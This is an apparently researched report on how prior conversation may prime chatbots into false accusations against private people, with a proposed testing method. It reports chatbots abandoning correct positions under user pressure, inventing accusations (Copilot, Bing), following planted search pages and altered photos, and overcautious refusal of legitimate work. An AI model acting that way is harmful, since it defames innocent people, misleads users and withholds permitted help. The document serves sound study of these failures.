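The model's position weakened most often when the simulated user appealed to emotion, on 44% of those turns compared with 22% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so the comparison doesn't prove that emotion was the cause. Still, someone who believes that Reyes ruined their family is likely to argue emotionally.

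The same models accepted the user's assumption less often, in 20% to 62% of cases, when it was a stereotype about a group. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models to refuse such claims. Similar training may also help models resist accusations against individuals, but the study did not include any such accusations.

Collapse rates leave out replies that drop the correction without asserting the falsehood, which Tang and colleagues call a *soft cave*. A reply can also give advice based on a premise without endorsing it. When the simulated user claimed that Vietnamese people are generally thieves, one model replied that a traveller didn't have to believe this but should "act as if they are". Similarly, a chatbot might advise an employer not to hire Reyes without ever stating that she was charged.

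*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of a user's disagreement from the effect of the answer the user supplies, using trivia questions and mostly small open models. When the user supplied a plausible wrong answer, the models changed many correct answers to wrong ones, usually moving towards the one supplied. Writing only "I think that's wrong" also made correct answers less stable, but in no particular direction. On this evidence, "You told me earlier she was charged" is riskier than "Are you sure?", because it gives the model a specific claim to repeat.

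The same experiments suggest that a false accusation would be hard to remove. Tran tried to correct 81 wrong answers that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, had repeated when asked again. Asking several more times corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording, but a user who asks a chatbot about Reyes usually doesn't know the right answer.

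## Which people and organisations are most exposed

The people at greatest risk may be those whose names a model recognises but about whom it has learned few facts. After ten minutes of conversation about embezzlers, a chatbot that has learned that Dana Reyes is an architect can still say so, and one that has learned nothing about her can reply that it doesn't recognise the name. This is a hypothesis, based on research into how models tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

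### How a model tells whether it knows a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition inside two sizes of Gemma 2, an earlier generation of Google's open models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

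They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down the list of numbers at a token's position into thousands of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. To find features that respond to known names, they computed a score for each one:

share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

"Do I Know This Entity?" identifies features inside a language model that respond to names the model knows, and others that respond to names it doesn't. To find features for known names, the researchers took the share of known names that activated each feature and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. For unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. The best features worked for all four kinds of entity tested, which were players, films, cities and songs. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

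To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them while the chat version of the model read a question. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. The model had also declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature.

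The unknown-name feature also reduced certain heads' attention to the name. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, less attention to the name leaves more for the rest of the prompt, which would be mostly about embezzlers after the embezzler chat. Ferrando and colleagues did not test prompts with earlier conversation, so the effect of the embezzler chat is an inference.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin, a made-up person, plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. Features inside the model that promote such replies were active by default. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features linked to known names suppressed these default features, and the model answered "basketball". When they switched on the known-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random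 sport.

The default came from chat training. Without the chat format, the same model wrote that Batkin plays pickleball.

### What later experiments found

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the Gemma experiments and confirmed that strengthening the unknown-name feature makes the model decline more often. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the share it declined rose from 33% to 79%. But this pushed the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set it to a high but natural value, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. So although the feature indicates whether a name is familiar, it is probably not the main factor in whether the model answers or declines.

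A broader signal did better in Llama 3.1 8B. Che and Li took the average difference between the model's lists of numbers for known and unknown names. Copying the signal's value from an unknown name to a known one reproduced 89% of the gap in how often the model declined. Copying it from a known name to an unknown one removed only 7% of the gap, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%.

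In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a recognition signal in the larger, newer Qwen3.6-27B too, but strengthening a single feature did not improve the model's choices about when to decline to answer. Removing 200 features raised the share of wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced the share of right answers from 8% to zero.

The default towards declining is also weaker in some models than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared two logits at the start of the reply:

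margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an admission of ignorance

On average, models favoured answering at least as much as declining for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one model to 41% in another. Components that favour answering acted in earlier layers than those that favour declining, which were often too weak to reverse the preference. The questions covered matters such as unknown facts and missing documents, not obscure people.

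Models also treat invented names as real. In *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark with questions about invented entities, Qwen2.5-14B did this 48% of the time and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B 64%.

A model starts answering before it writes any accusing word, so earlier conversation could contribute to a false accusation in two stages. First, the embezzler chat contains a series of confident replies about other people, which might make another confident reply more likely. Then, once the model has written "Dana Reyes is known for", the earlier mentions of embezzlement make words such as "embezzling" more likely to follow. No known experiment has tested the first stage.

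### Familiar names with few facts behind them

The Anthropic researchers found one clear case of a model that recognised a name but lacked the fact it needed. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it declined without any intervention.

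The wrong title was a plausible guess, since Karpathy works in the same field. After a conversation about embezzlers, a plausible guess about a somewhat familiar name might involve embezzlement. The hypothesis assumes that such a name is familiar enough for the model to answer, but that the model has too few facts about the person to outweigh the influence of the earlier conversation.

A language model with only partial information about Reuben Binns, an academic at Oxford, may have made false claims about him. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, describe a website that quoted him on whether robots can feel emotions and called him a professor of artificial intelligence at Cambridge. He did not recall speaking to the site. The job title was nearly right, but the university was wrong and the quotation was apparently invented. Binns and Edwards assume that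 a language model wrote the text but cannot prove it.

No known study has tested the hypothesis with accusations. The Gemma experiments cannot settle it even for harmless facts, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded every entity that fell between known and unknown, and the hypothesis is about those entities.

Evidence from three newer models suggests that fame alone does not usually lead them to claim knowledge they lack. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two entities they knew more about. When a model knew only the less famous entity, it chose the more famous one at most 9% of the time and often declined to choose. There were only 14 to 69 such pairs per model.

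The hypothesis also depends on the model declining to answer when it doesn't recognise a name. If it answers anyway, as the Qwen models often did in *HalluLens*, completely unknown people may be the most exposed, because the model has no facts about them.

### When a common association displaces a rarer one

A model can also go wrong about someone it does have information on, if a more common pattern gets in the way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this *knowledge overshadowing*. It occurs when a request contains two conditions but the model answers as if it contained only the more common one:

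P(answer | common condition, rare condition) ≈ P(answer | common condition)

The researchers, for example, asked the open model OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists. The list included Fei-Fei Li but also two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, because "AI scientist" had overshadowed "female". The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones, though the count probably missed some, since the model could name Li.

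They then trained models on invented facts in which one pattern, such as a kind of answer, was 10 to 100 times as common as another. They measured how often the model gave the common answer to the rare question, as a percentage of how often it gave that answer to the common question. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

| What the question tested | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
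| Date of an event | 46% | 50% | 59% | 71% |
| Place of an event | 51% | 59% | 68% | 74% |
| A person's gender | 58% | 60% | 63% | 68% |
| A question containing "not" | 73% | 77% | 82% | 83% |

Errors increased with the imbalance in every task. They also increased when the text shared between cases was long and the text distinguishing them was short. A long conversation about embezzlement followed by a two-word name is similar, but the model in the experiment had learned the long passages in training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

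Larger models tended to do worse. On random strings of tokens, the average error rate rose from 77% in the smallest Pythia model to 82% in the largest. However, none of the models in these training experiments had more than 7 billion parameters, and the researchers chose the imbalances themselves. The percentages therefore say little about how often a current chatbot makes such errors, and none of the tasks involved an accusation. (Zhang and colleagues also use the effect to correct a model as it writes, which is a matter for the defences.)

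Overshadowing could affect anyone whose name or role usually appears with somebody else's crime. If nearly everything written about "Dana Reyes" concerned a convicted fraudster, a question about "Dana Reyes, the architect" might still get an answer about the fraudster. The same could happen to a reporter or witness who has a rare name but often appears in texts about crime, because the people named in such texts are usually defendants.

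### Martin Bernklau and Jeffrey Battle

In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot falsely attributed crimes, including child molestation, to Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter who had covered them. His name had appeared many times alongside those crimes.

Jeffrey Battle is a professor and technology expert who calls himself the Aerospace Professor. According to Binns and Edwards, a search tool attributed to him the acts of a convicted terrorist with the same name, who had "declared war on the USA".

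Both errors arose from search results or stored associations, and neither case shows any sign that earlier conversation contributed. They illustrate which people are easy to confuse with criminals. Earlier conversation might make false accusations against such people even more likely, but that is an inference.

The case of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, is more like Bernklau's than Battle's. Hood had helped expose the bribery scandal as a whistleblower, so his name appeared in accounts of the crime. The same risk presumably applies to auditors, lawyers, judges and victims. They may be exposed even if plenty has been written about them, because the risk comes from their names appearing alongside descriptions of crimes.

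### Famous and little-known people

Li and Shi made the broadest comparison of how well models know different names. They asked 36 models about 4,685 people, organisations, tools and other entities, giving a short description of each, such as a person's job and field. They counted a model as recognising an entity if it stated at least one specific, true fact that it could not have guessed from the description. The table shows the average share of models that recognised an entity.

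| Group | Share of models that recognised them |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics | 98% |
| Open-source software projects | 87% |
| Computer science academics | 55% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| People listed as authors of GPT-5's system card | 9% |

The share was at most 2% for invented people, so even the lowest figures in the table reflect some real knowledge. The study measured recognition, not false accusations, and scored wrong answers and refusals alike as zero. A low figure therefore does not mean that models invented facts about that group.

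Fame should offer some protection when a user asks about a person by name, but it may increase the risk when a user asks for a list of offenders. It seems to have done so for the philosophers on the false lists that Palacios-González received. Someone the model has little information about is unlikely to appear on such a list.

Fame also offers little protection if the model is small, as Senator Blackburn's experience with the smallest version of Gemma 3 suggests.

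People who are well known in one profession or one town fall between these extremes. The researchers in the table, whom 40% of the models recognised, are an example. One model may recognise a person whom another does not, so a test on a single chatbot could miss the risk.

News coverage may put people who were briefly notorious at greater risk. Li and Shi found that models' recognition of 258 news events depended much more on how intense public attention was at its peak than on how long it lasted. If that also holds for people, a model would recognise a heavily publicised accusation more readily than an acquittal that got little attention months later.

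### People who share a name

A person who shares a name with someone famous may be at risk even if the model knows nothing about that person. The name activates the model's familiarity signal, and the model then states facts about the famous namesake. Wang and Song saw a mild form of this when Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a job applicant a higher leadership rating for having a celebrity's name. A notorious namesake might lower the rating instead.

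Common names cause a different problem, because the training text contains facts about many people who share the name. Li and Shi cite an earlier study in which models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames about half as often as other researchers. In their own questions, Li and Shi included each person's role and employer to make clear who was meant. If a user types only "Dana Reyes", the model may pick one person with that name or combine facts about several. Li and Shi gave no credit for a biography of the wrong person, but they do not report how often models produced one.

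The form of the name matters too. Che and Li asked the same questions about 500 entities under a common name and a rare alias, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11 percentage points higher with the common name. The test was not about accusations, but by analogy, a model might be less accurate about a woman under her maiden name than under her married one, and so more easily influenced by earlier conversation.

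### Organisations

Models tend to recognise organisations and products more often than the people behind them. In Li and Shi's results, 89% of the models recognised the AI company Perplexity, 75% recognised its founder Aravind Srinivas, and 28% recognised his co-founder Johnny Ho. If stored facts protect against false claims primed by earlier conversation, a well-known company should be less exposed than most of its staff.

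Large companies have real lawsuits and fines in their records, which a model can exaggerate or wrongly attribute to a competitor. If a conversation has been about money laundering, a model asked about a bank could mix a real fine with an invented conviction. No known study has measured how often this happens.

Existing studies of companies and political parties cover other kinds of error, such as wrong headquarters or misstated policies. Ferrando and colleagues did not include organisations, so nobody has confirmed that the features they found respond to a company's name as they do to a basketball player's.

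The evidence gap is widest for small organisations. The companies in Li and Shi's study came largely from the technology industry, and far less has been written about a local care home, school or building firm. Such an organisation may share its name with several others, and a false claim of abuse or fraud could drive away most of its customers. It is an open question whether a prime puts it at more or less risk than a private person with an equally obscure name.

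## How to measure the risk of false accusations

Nobody has measured how often earlier conversation leads a chatbot to accuse a private person or a local care home of something that never happened. A controlled experiment could measure this, and studies of other problems have already developed most of the method. The rate would depend heavily on the situation, so a tester first has to specify which situation to test.

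### Describing the situation

Four questions describe a situation well enough to test it.

| Question | Possible answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the earlier text? | The user, a web page the software retrieved, the chatbot's stored memory, or someone who shared a conversation | The user |
| What kind of prime is it? | A theme, a list of offenders, a question that assumes guilt, or the model's own earlier answers | A conversation about embezzlers |
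| Whom does it affect? | A stranger to the model, a half-familiar name, an offender's namesake, or an organisation | Dana Reyes, about whom the model knows almost nothing |
| What claim results? | A crime, misconduct, incompetence, or a link to an offender | A conviction for embezzlement |

The source of the earlier text affects who could notice the problem. A user who has typed ten questions about embezzlers can guess why the next answer mentions fraud. An employer whose chatbot stores notes on past conversations might discuss fraud on Monday and ask about Reyes on Friday, and nothing on the screen would connect the two. Someone who continues a conversation that a colleague shared may never read the beginning. A search tool can also add a page about convicted fraudsters to the conversation without the user ever opening it.

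Any of these channels can carry text written to mislead. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, sort such manipulation by its target: the content itself, the social context around it (such as comments), the evidence a system retrieves, and the system's process for checking claims. A planted web page falls under retrieved evidence. The page may contain a false claim about Reyes or only accounts of other people's thefts. A test that mixes the two kinds of page can't show whether false evidence or a prime caused an accusation.

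### Matching the prompts

For the example in the table, the test needs a primed conversation and a control that differs from it only in the crimes. If the primed conversation has six exchanges about how eight named embezzlers moved money, a good control would have six exchanges of similar length about how eight named founders raised money. A control about bread would be worse, because any difference in the answers could then come from the names or the talk of business rather than from the crimes.

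A third version contains only the question. Comparing it with the control shows whether a long conversation about named people changes the answers even when it mentions no crimes. The tester should also write several wordings of each conversation, in case one contains an unusual phrase that affects the results.

The final question must be the same every time and must not suggest wrongdoing. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* describes a test in which Ahrefs, which makes software for search marketing, questioned chatbots about an invented brand. A critic named Montti judged 49 of the 56 questions to be leading, which would leave seven to show how the chatbots answered when the question suggested nothing.

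Questions that assume guilt need a separate test, with a neutral question in a new conversation as the control. HAUNT, the test with invented film scenes, has a similar check.

### Choosing the names

A tester who chooses by hand which names follow the embezzler conversation might favour names that resemble those in crime reports. Assigning the names at random prevents this. Testing every name after both conversations, in separate sessions, is better still, with the version of each conversation chosen at random for each name.

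A tester can easily invent thousands of names. Any specific accusation against an invented person is false, provided that no real person has the same name, so the tester should search for each name before using it. But a model may respond differently to an invented name than to the name of a real person it has only a little information about, and such people may be at the greatest risk of false accusations.

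Testing models on real people who have agreed to take part fills some of that gap. In *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), the computer scientist Martin Monperrus asked 29 models for his own biography and checked the answers himself. He isn't widely known, has no known namesakes, and can spot errors that no public record would reveal. Thirteen models made no factual errors, while Grok 4 made at least nine. The errors he lists include wrong universities, invented awards and a false birth date, but no accusations. He used a single neutral prompt, so the study gives a baseline for one person but doesn't test priming.

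Volunteers are unlikely to be typical. Academics, for example, leave more traces online than most people. Testers should therefore ask each model a few harmless questions about each volunteer in a new conversation, and report how well the model recognises them.

It also helps to include a few public figures with well-documented convictions. Without them, a chatbot that refused to discuss anyone's past would get a perfect score. A test has to be able to detect *over-correction*, which means withholding a true and relevant fact to avoid stating false ones.

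### Collecting the answers

Each answer should come from a new conversation, with the same settings as the service that people use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce variation between answers, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. At zero, an accusation that would normally appear in 1 of 500 answers will probably never appear. With an open model, the tester can also compute the log probability of a chosen accusation directly, but accusations can take many forms, and sampling is the practical way to find the ones nobody thought of.

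The tester should record the model's version, the date, and whether memory and web search were really on. In *Who Gets Named*, for example, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models to use web search to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers. His first 600 requests to OpenAI went through an interface that did not search the web for that model and gave no warning, so he had to collect all 600 answers again. Even afterwards, 23% of the OpenAI answers cited no source.

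Stored memory may also contain details about the user. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 models gave different facts when asked identical questions on behalf of users from different demographic groups. A test of primes in memory would have to keep such details the same in both conditions.

### Scoring the answers

The tester then splits each answer into single claims and records whom each claim is about. The tester should look for every person and organisation in the answer, because a model could clear Reyes and accuse her employer. Żatuchin's list of 939 real professionals covered only about 7% of the mentions of individuals that a broader search found. His software also failed to match names that began with a letter outside the English alphabet, so one car salesperson whom the models named in 19 answers got a score of zero.

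The tester then assigns each answer about Reyes to a category.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Assertion | "Dana Reyes was convicted of embezzlement in 2019." |
| Hedged suggestion | "She may have been involved in a fraud case." |
| Repetition of the user's claim | "You mentioned that she was charged with fraud." |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss private individuals." |
| No accusation | "I have no information about her." |

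The categories need separate counts. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots with false claims that are already circulating. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* counts an answer as misinformation whether it repeats the claim confidently or adds only a caveat. That makes sense for a public warning, but a combined count would miss the change if a prime turned hedged suggestions into assertions. In the embezzler test, no answer should fall into the category for repeating the user's claim, because the user makes no claim about Reyes. If one does, the model has invented an accusation and attributed it to the user.

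Seriousness needs a scale that the tester fixes before reading any answers. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), on detecting posts that may break German defamation law, divides a similar judgement into steps. These include whether the target is a living individual or a specific group, whether the statement is disparaging, and whether it is a value judgement or a factual claim. For false accusations, only factual claims count, because nobody can check an opinion against a record. A simple scale for those claims might be:

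1. a minor failing, such as missing deadlines
2. incompetence that could cost someone a job
3. dishonesty or misconduct, such as falsifying invoices or harassing a colleague
4. a serious crime

Results should give the number of claims at each level. An average would treat four missed deadlines as equal to one serious crime.

Reviewers then check each claim against court records, news archives or the volunteer's own knowledge, without knowing which conversation came before it. A claim that a real person committed an offence may be true even if reviewers find no record of it, so they need to be able to answer "could not verify". *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) is a useful model for this step. Its author compared a machine-written autobiography with the records of her own life. She set the labelling rules before counting and attached a source and a note to every verdict.

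A second model can do some of the checking for errors. Monperrus gave several models a list of known errors and asked which ones appeared in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of them and was nearly always right when it flagged one. GPT-4o-mini found 34%, and about three quarters of its flags were wrong. The test didn't measure how well a model finds errors that aren't on the list.

False alarms are a particular problem when accusations are rare. Suppose the true counts are 2 accusations in 1,000 control answers and 14 in 1,000 primed ones, and a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. That adds about 10 to each count, giving 12 and 24, so a sevenfold difference appears twofold. People should therefore read every answer the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

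### A worked example

Suppose that human reviewers have confirmed those counts. The false accusation rate is 0.2% in the control answers and 1.4% in the primed ones, so the difference is 1.2 percentage points. The *standard error* measures how much that difference would typically vary by chance if the tester repeated the experiment. For two independent sets of answers it is

√(0.002 × 0.998 / 1,000 + 0.014 × 0.986 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0040

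A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated difference, which here gives a range of about 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points. If testers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

The ratio of the two rates is 7. Its interval is easiest to compute on a logarithmic scale:

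ln 7 ± 1.96 × √(1/2 − 1/1,000 + 1/14 − 1/1,000)

The interval runs from about 1.6 to 31 when converted back. It is wide because the control answers contained only two accusations. One more would have reduced the ratio to 4.7, and one fewer would have raised it to 14.

The difference and the ratio are both worth reporting. The difference measures the practical effect, about 12 extra false accusations per 1,000 primed answers. The ratio measures the strength of the prime, but it can be large even when the risk is tiny if the control rate is close to zero.

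Another check needs almost no formula. If the prime had no effect, each of the 16 accusations would be equally likely to appear in either set. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction, would then happen by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

### Why answers about the same name are not independent

All these calculations assume that the 1,000 answers in each set are independent. They wouldn't be if the tester used 50 names and collected 20 answers about each. If all 14 primed accusations concerned one person, they would be strong evidence of a problem with that name, perhaps because of a notorious namesake, but weak evidence about anyone else. If they concerned 14 different people, the prime would look like a general risk. The formulas above give the same interval in both cases.

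The *design effect* corrects for this. With m answers per name, it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between answers about the same name. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. Żatuchin collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and the correlation within a prompt was 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so his 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones.

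If the same correlation applied to the 50 names, each set of 1,000 answers would be worth about 169 independent answers. The interval for the difference would widen to between −0.7 and 3.1 percentage points, which includes zero, so the result would no longer rule out that the prime had no effect. Żatuchin measured whether models named a professional at all, which they did in about a quarter of answers. The correlation for rare accusations could be quite different, and a tester would have to estimate it from the data.

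More names help more than extra answers about the same ones. Miller divides the variance of an average score into two parts, which for this test gives

variance = (B + W / K) / n

where n is the number of names and K the number of answers about each. B is the variation in the true rate between names, and W is the average chance variation between answers about one name. Increasing K reduces only the W part. In the example, collecting 40 answers per name instead of 20 would raise the effective number from 169 to only about 181. Keeping 20 answers but using 100 names would raise it to about 339.

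On one reading test, where several questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library that makes this correction.

The tester can recover some precision by using the same names after both conversations, computing the difference for each name, and then analysing those differences. If the model makes accusations about some names more often than others, whatever the earlier conversation, the subtraction removes that part of the variation.

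A tester also has to say what population the result describes. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a test from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Performance on the wider population is more uncertain because the tested questions are only a sample. A rate for 50 volunteers may be precise for those 50 but weak evidence about private people in general.

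### What a result of zero means

Suppose a chatbot makes no false accusations in 300 independent trials. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a rate just under 1% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after n trials with no false accusations is 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials with no false accusations.

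Clustering weakens the result further. If the 300 trials were 20 answers about each of 15 people, with Żatuchin's correlation, they would provide only as much information as about 51 independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 6%.

A tester should calculate how many answers the test needs before starting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false accusation rate from 0.2% to 1.4%, a test needs roughly 860 independent answers in each set. To detect a rise from 0.01% to 0.2%, it needs roughly 4,600, although the formula is only approximate for events this rare.

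### Three studies of manipulated evidence

Three studies from 2026 measured how manipulated material changes the answers commercial and open models give users. Their designs solve problems that would also arise in a priming test, though none of the studies tested priming.

| Study | Change | Main result | Difference from priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search agents | Misleading pages among search results | 0.0% to 31.4% of answers recommended the planted target | The pages make claims about the target |
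| Product recommendations | An invented brand in place of a real one | 13.3% to 73.8% of answers named the invented brand | The pages are false evidence about the brand |
| Altered photographs | Small changes to an image | 22.2% to 54.4% of answers named the wrong person the attacker had chosen | The model misperceives the image, and no earlier conversation is involved |

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that search the web and then advise the user, using 44 tasks in health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers saved real search results, inserted misleading pages into copies of them, and ran each task with both versions. They counted a failure only when the final answer recommended the attacker's product or service, because a model can retrieve a page without following its recommendation.

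Hidden text almost never worked. On average, pages that seemed authoritative succeeded in 14% of cases, several apparently independent pages that agreed succeeded in 25%, and sources that also cited one another succeeded in 37%. Adding different sources increased the success rate, but repeating the same one had little effect. A priming test could make the same comparison by mentioning either eight different embezzlers or one embezzler eight times.

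The yes-or-no score missed some of the influence. The researchers also scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's goal. In the attacks with linked sources, 15% of the answers marked as failed attacks still scored at least 0.3 higher on this scale than with clean results. A hedged suggestion about Reyes would be a similar partial effect.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted target in 264 attacks. By the rule of thumb for zero observed events, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and the uncertainty is greater than that because the attacks reused the same 44 tasks. In a smaller test without any manipulation, the model was overcautious and rejected a legitimate software project in 8 of 10 cases.

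Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested 12 models on 225 products. They replaced a real brand with an invented one in saved search results and changed nothing else on the page, which is close to an ideal control. With three altered pages at the top of the results, the models named the invented brand in 43% of answers on average. With a single altered page, they named it in up to 27% of cases when the page was at the top, but in only 1% to 4% when it was lower down. A test of primes should therefore also vary where the prime appears.

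Luo and Chen also checked whether the answers they counted actually recommended the invented brand. They had counted any answer that named it, which could have included warnings against it, but 99% of the 1,154 counted answers listed it as a recommendation. With unaltered pages, the brand appeared in none of 275 answers. They give an upper limit of 1.38% for that rate, using a more cautious formula than 3/n.

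The models were most vulnerable where they had little reliable knowledge of the real brands. They named an invented restaurant in 82% of answers but an invented phone or computer brand in 23%. Similarly, one hypothesis is that people are most exposed to false accusations when a model has few facts about them. This is only an analogy, because false evidence and primes may work differently, and making a recommendation is different from making an accusation.

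Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, subtly altered photographs of ten public figures so that a model would mistake each person for each of the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. The four models tested failed to name the true person in 84% to 96% of cases. They named the intended wrong person less often, from 22.2% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 54.4% for Grok 4.2. The researchers left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 because both declined to identify people in images.

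The two measures correspond to different risks, because naming an innocent person can harm that person in a way that failing to recognise someone does not. In one demonstration, the researchers altered an image of a news article about a drug arrest, and Grok named a famous businessman as the article's subject in all five attempts. The 90 pairings use only ten source photographs, so they are less informative than 90 separate people would be.

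### What existing benchmarks miss

No known benchmark combines primes, named people and damaging claims. The closest is the manual check in *Apertus 1.5*, which used a two-stage prompt about an invented lawsuit. The technical report mentions large differences between languages and between names, but gives no rates and describes no control prompts.

The Apertus models' many refusals are also hard to interpret. On a separate set of requests that look unsafe but are often harmless, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after its first stage of chat training to 81.5% in the final version. A model that refuses this often may avoid accusing people without being better at telling true claims from false ones.

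Other tests contain some of the necessary parts.

| Test | What it covers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Monperrus | A consenting real person | Primes, and more than one person |
| NewsGuard | False news claims, with neutral and leading questions | Accusations that the model invents |
| Full Fact | Claims that fact-checkers are investigating | Primed questions |
| *AdversaRiskQA* | False information in the prompt | A focus on named people |
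| Ren and colleagues | Real conversations | Conversations with redacted names |
| *SafePyramid* | Requests for help with damaging statements | Accusations that nobody asked for |

NewsGuard's audits come closest to comparing primed and control prompts. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the audits cover facts about companies and brands as well as politics and health, and use three kinds of prompt: neutral ones, leading ones, and ones that imitate someone who wants to spread a false claim. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time.

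Averaging error rates across neutral, leading and malicious prompts can hide large differences. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* reports that a NewsGuard audit of Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, found error rates of about 10% for neutral prompts, 60% for leading ones and 80% for malicious ones. These figures are second-hand. Because leading questions can themselves contain the false claim, the figures measure how often the chatbot accepts a falsehood more than how often it invents one.

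NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading prompts much as Volokh defended his, by arguing that real users ask such questions. That justifies including leading prompts, but not combining them with neutral ones in a single rate. Since February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, have instead asked several chatbots neutral questions about claims the reporters are checking. This measures ordinary errors but not the effect of wording.

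*AdversaRiskQA* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk subjects, found no significant link between misinformation planted in a prompt and the accuracy of long answers from one Qwen3 model. But it groups its questions by subject rather than by the person they concern, so a low average error rate could hide a few dangerous claims about individuals.

Real conversations should be the best place to look for false accusations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) found errors in 31.4% of 800 exchanges from 2023. But it excluded conversations in which the original collectors had removed personal names for privacy, and those that a filter had marked as unsafe. Both choices were reasonable for the paper's purpose, but together they probably removed many of the conversations in which a chatbot might have accused someone.

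*SafePyramid* includes scenarios in which the user asks for damaging text, such as an exposé of a business owner based on anonymous tips. Even if a content filter handled all of these correctly, the chatbot might still accuse Reyes when answering an innocent question.

Measures of priming, such as the Leak-Rate and the log-odds shift, show by contrast that earlier text has changed an answer, but not whether the answer is false or harmful. A benchmark that measures both could combine the koala experiment's pairs of names, Monperrus's volunteers and a scale of how serious each accusation is. These parts already exist, so the main obstacle may be the risk of harming the people the benchmark names.

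### Testing without harming the people named

A test of this kind is meant to produce false accusations, and a false accusation against a real person can do harm if it becomes public. A web page that quotes it may later turn up in search results or training text. Bing repeated the false accusation against Jonathan Turley after finding a column in which he denied it, so even clearly labelling an accusation as false may not stop a model from repeating it.

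Luo and Chen added invented brands to saved copies of web pages because putting them on the live web would have misled real shoppers, and they could not have undone it once search engines had indexed the pages. A test of accusations should likewise use private copies, and accounts that do not share conversations or let the provider train on them.

Most of the test can use invented names. Volunteers' consent should cover the kinds of accusation that may appear, who will read them and how long the tester will keep them. They should be able to withdraw, and to choose whether they see the answers about them. Żatuchin's way of listing professionals is worth copying because each entry came from one public profile, so he could easily remove anyone who asked.

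A volunteer's consent doesn't cover everyone an answer might name, because a false story about her could also accuse her brother or her employer. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* names other people only where the author's published work already does, and it marks two names in the generated text as invented. The safest course in a test for false accusations is to replace all names with codes before anyone outside the team sees the answers.

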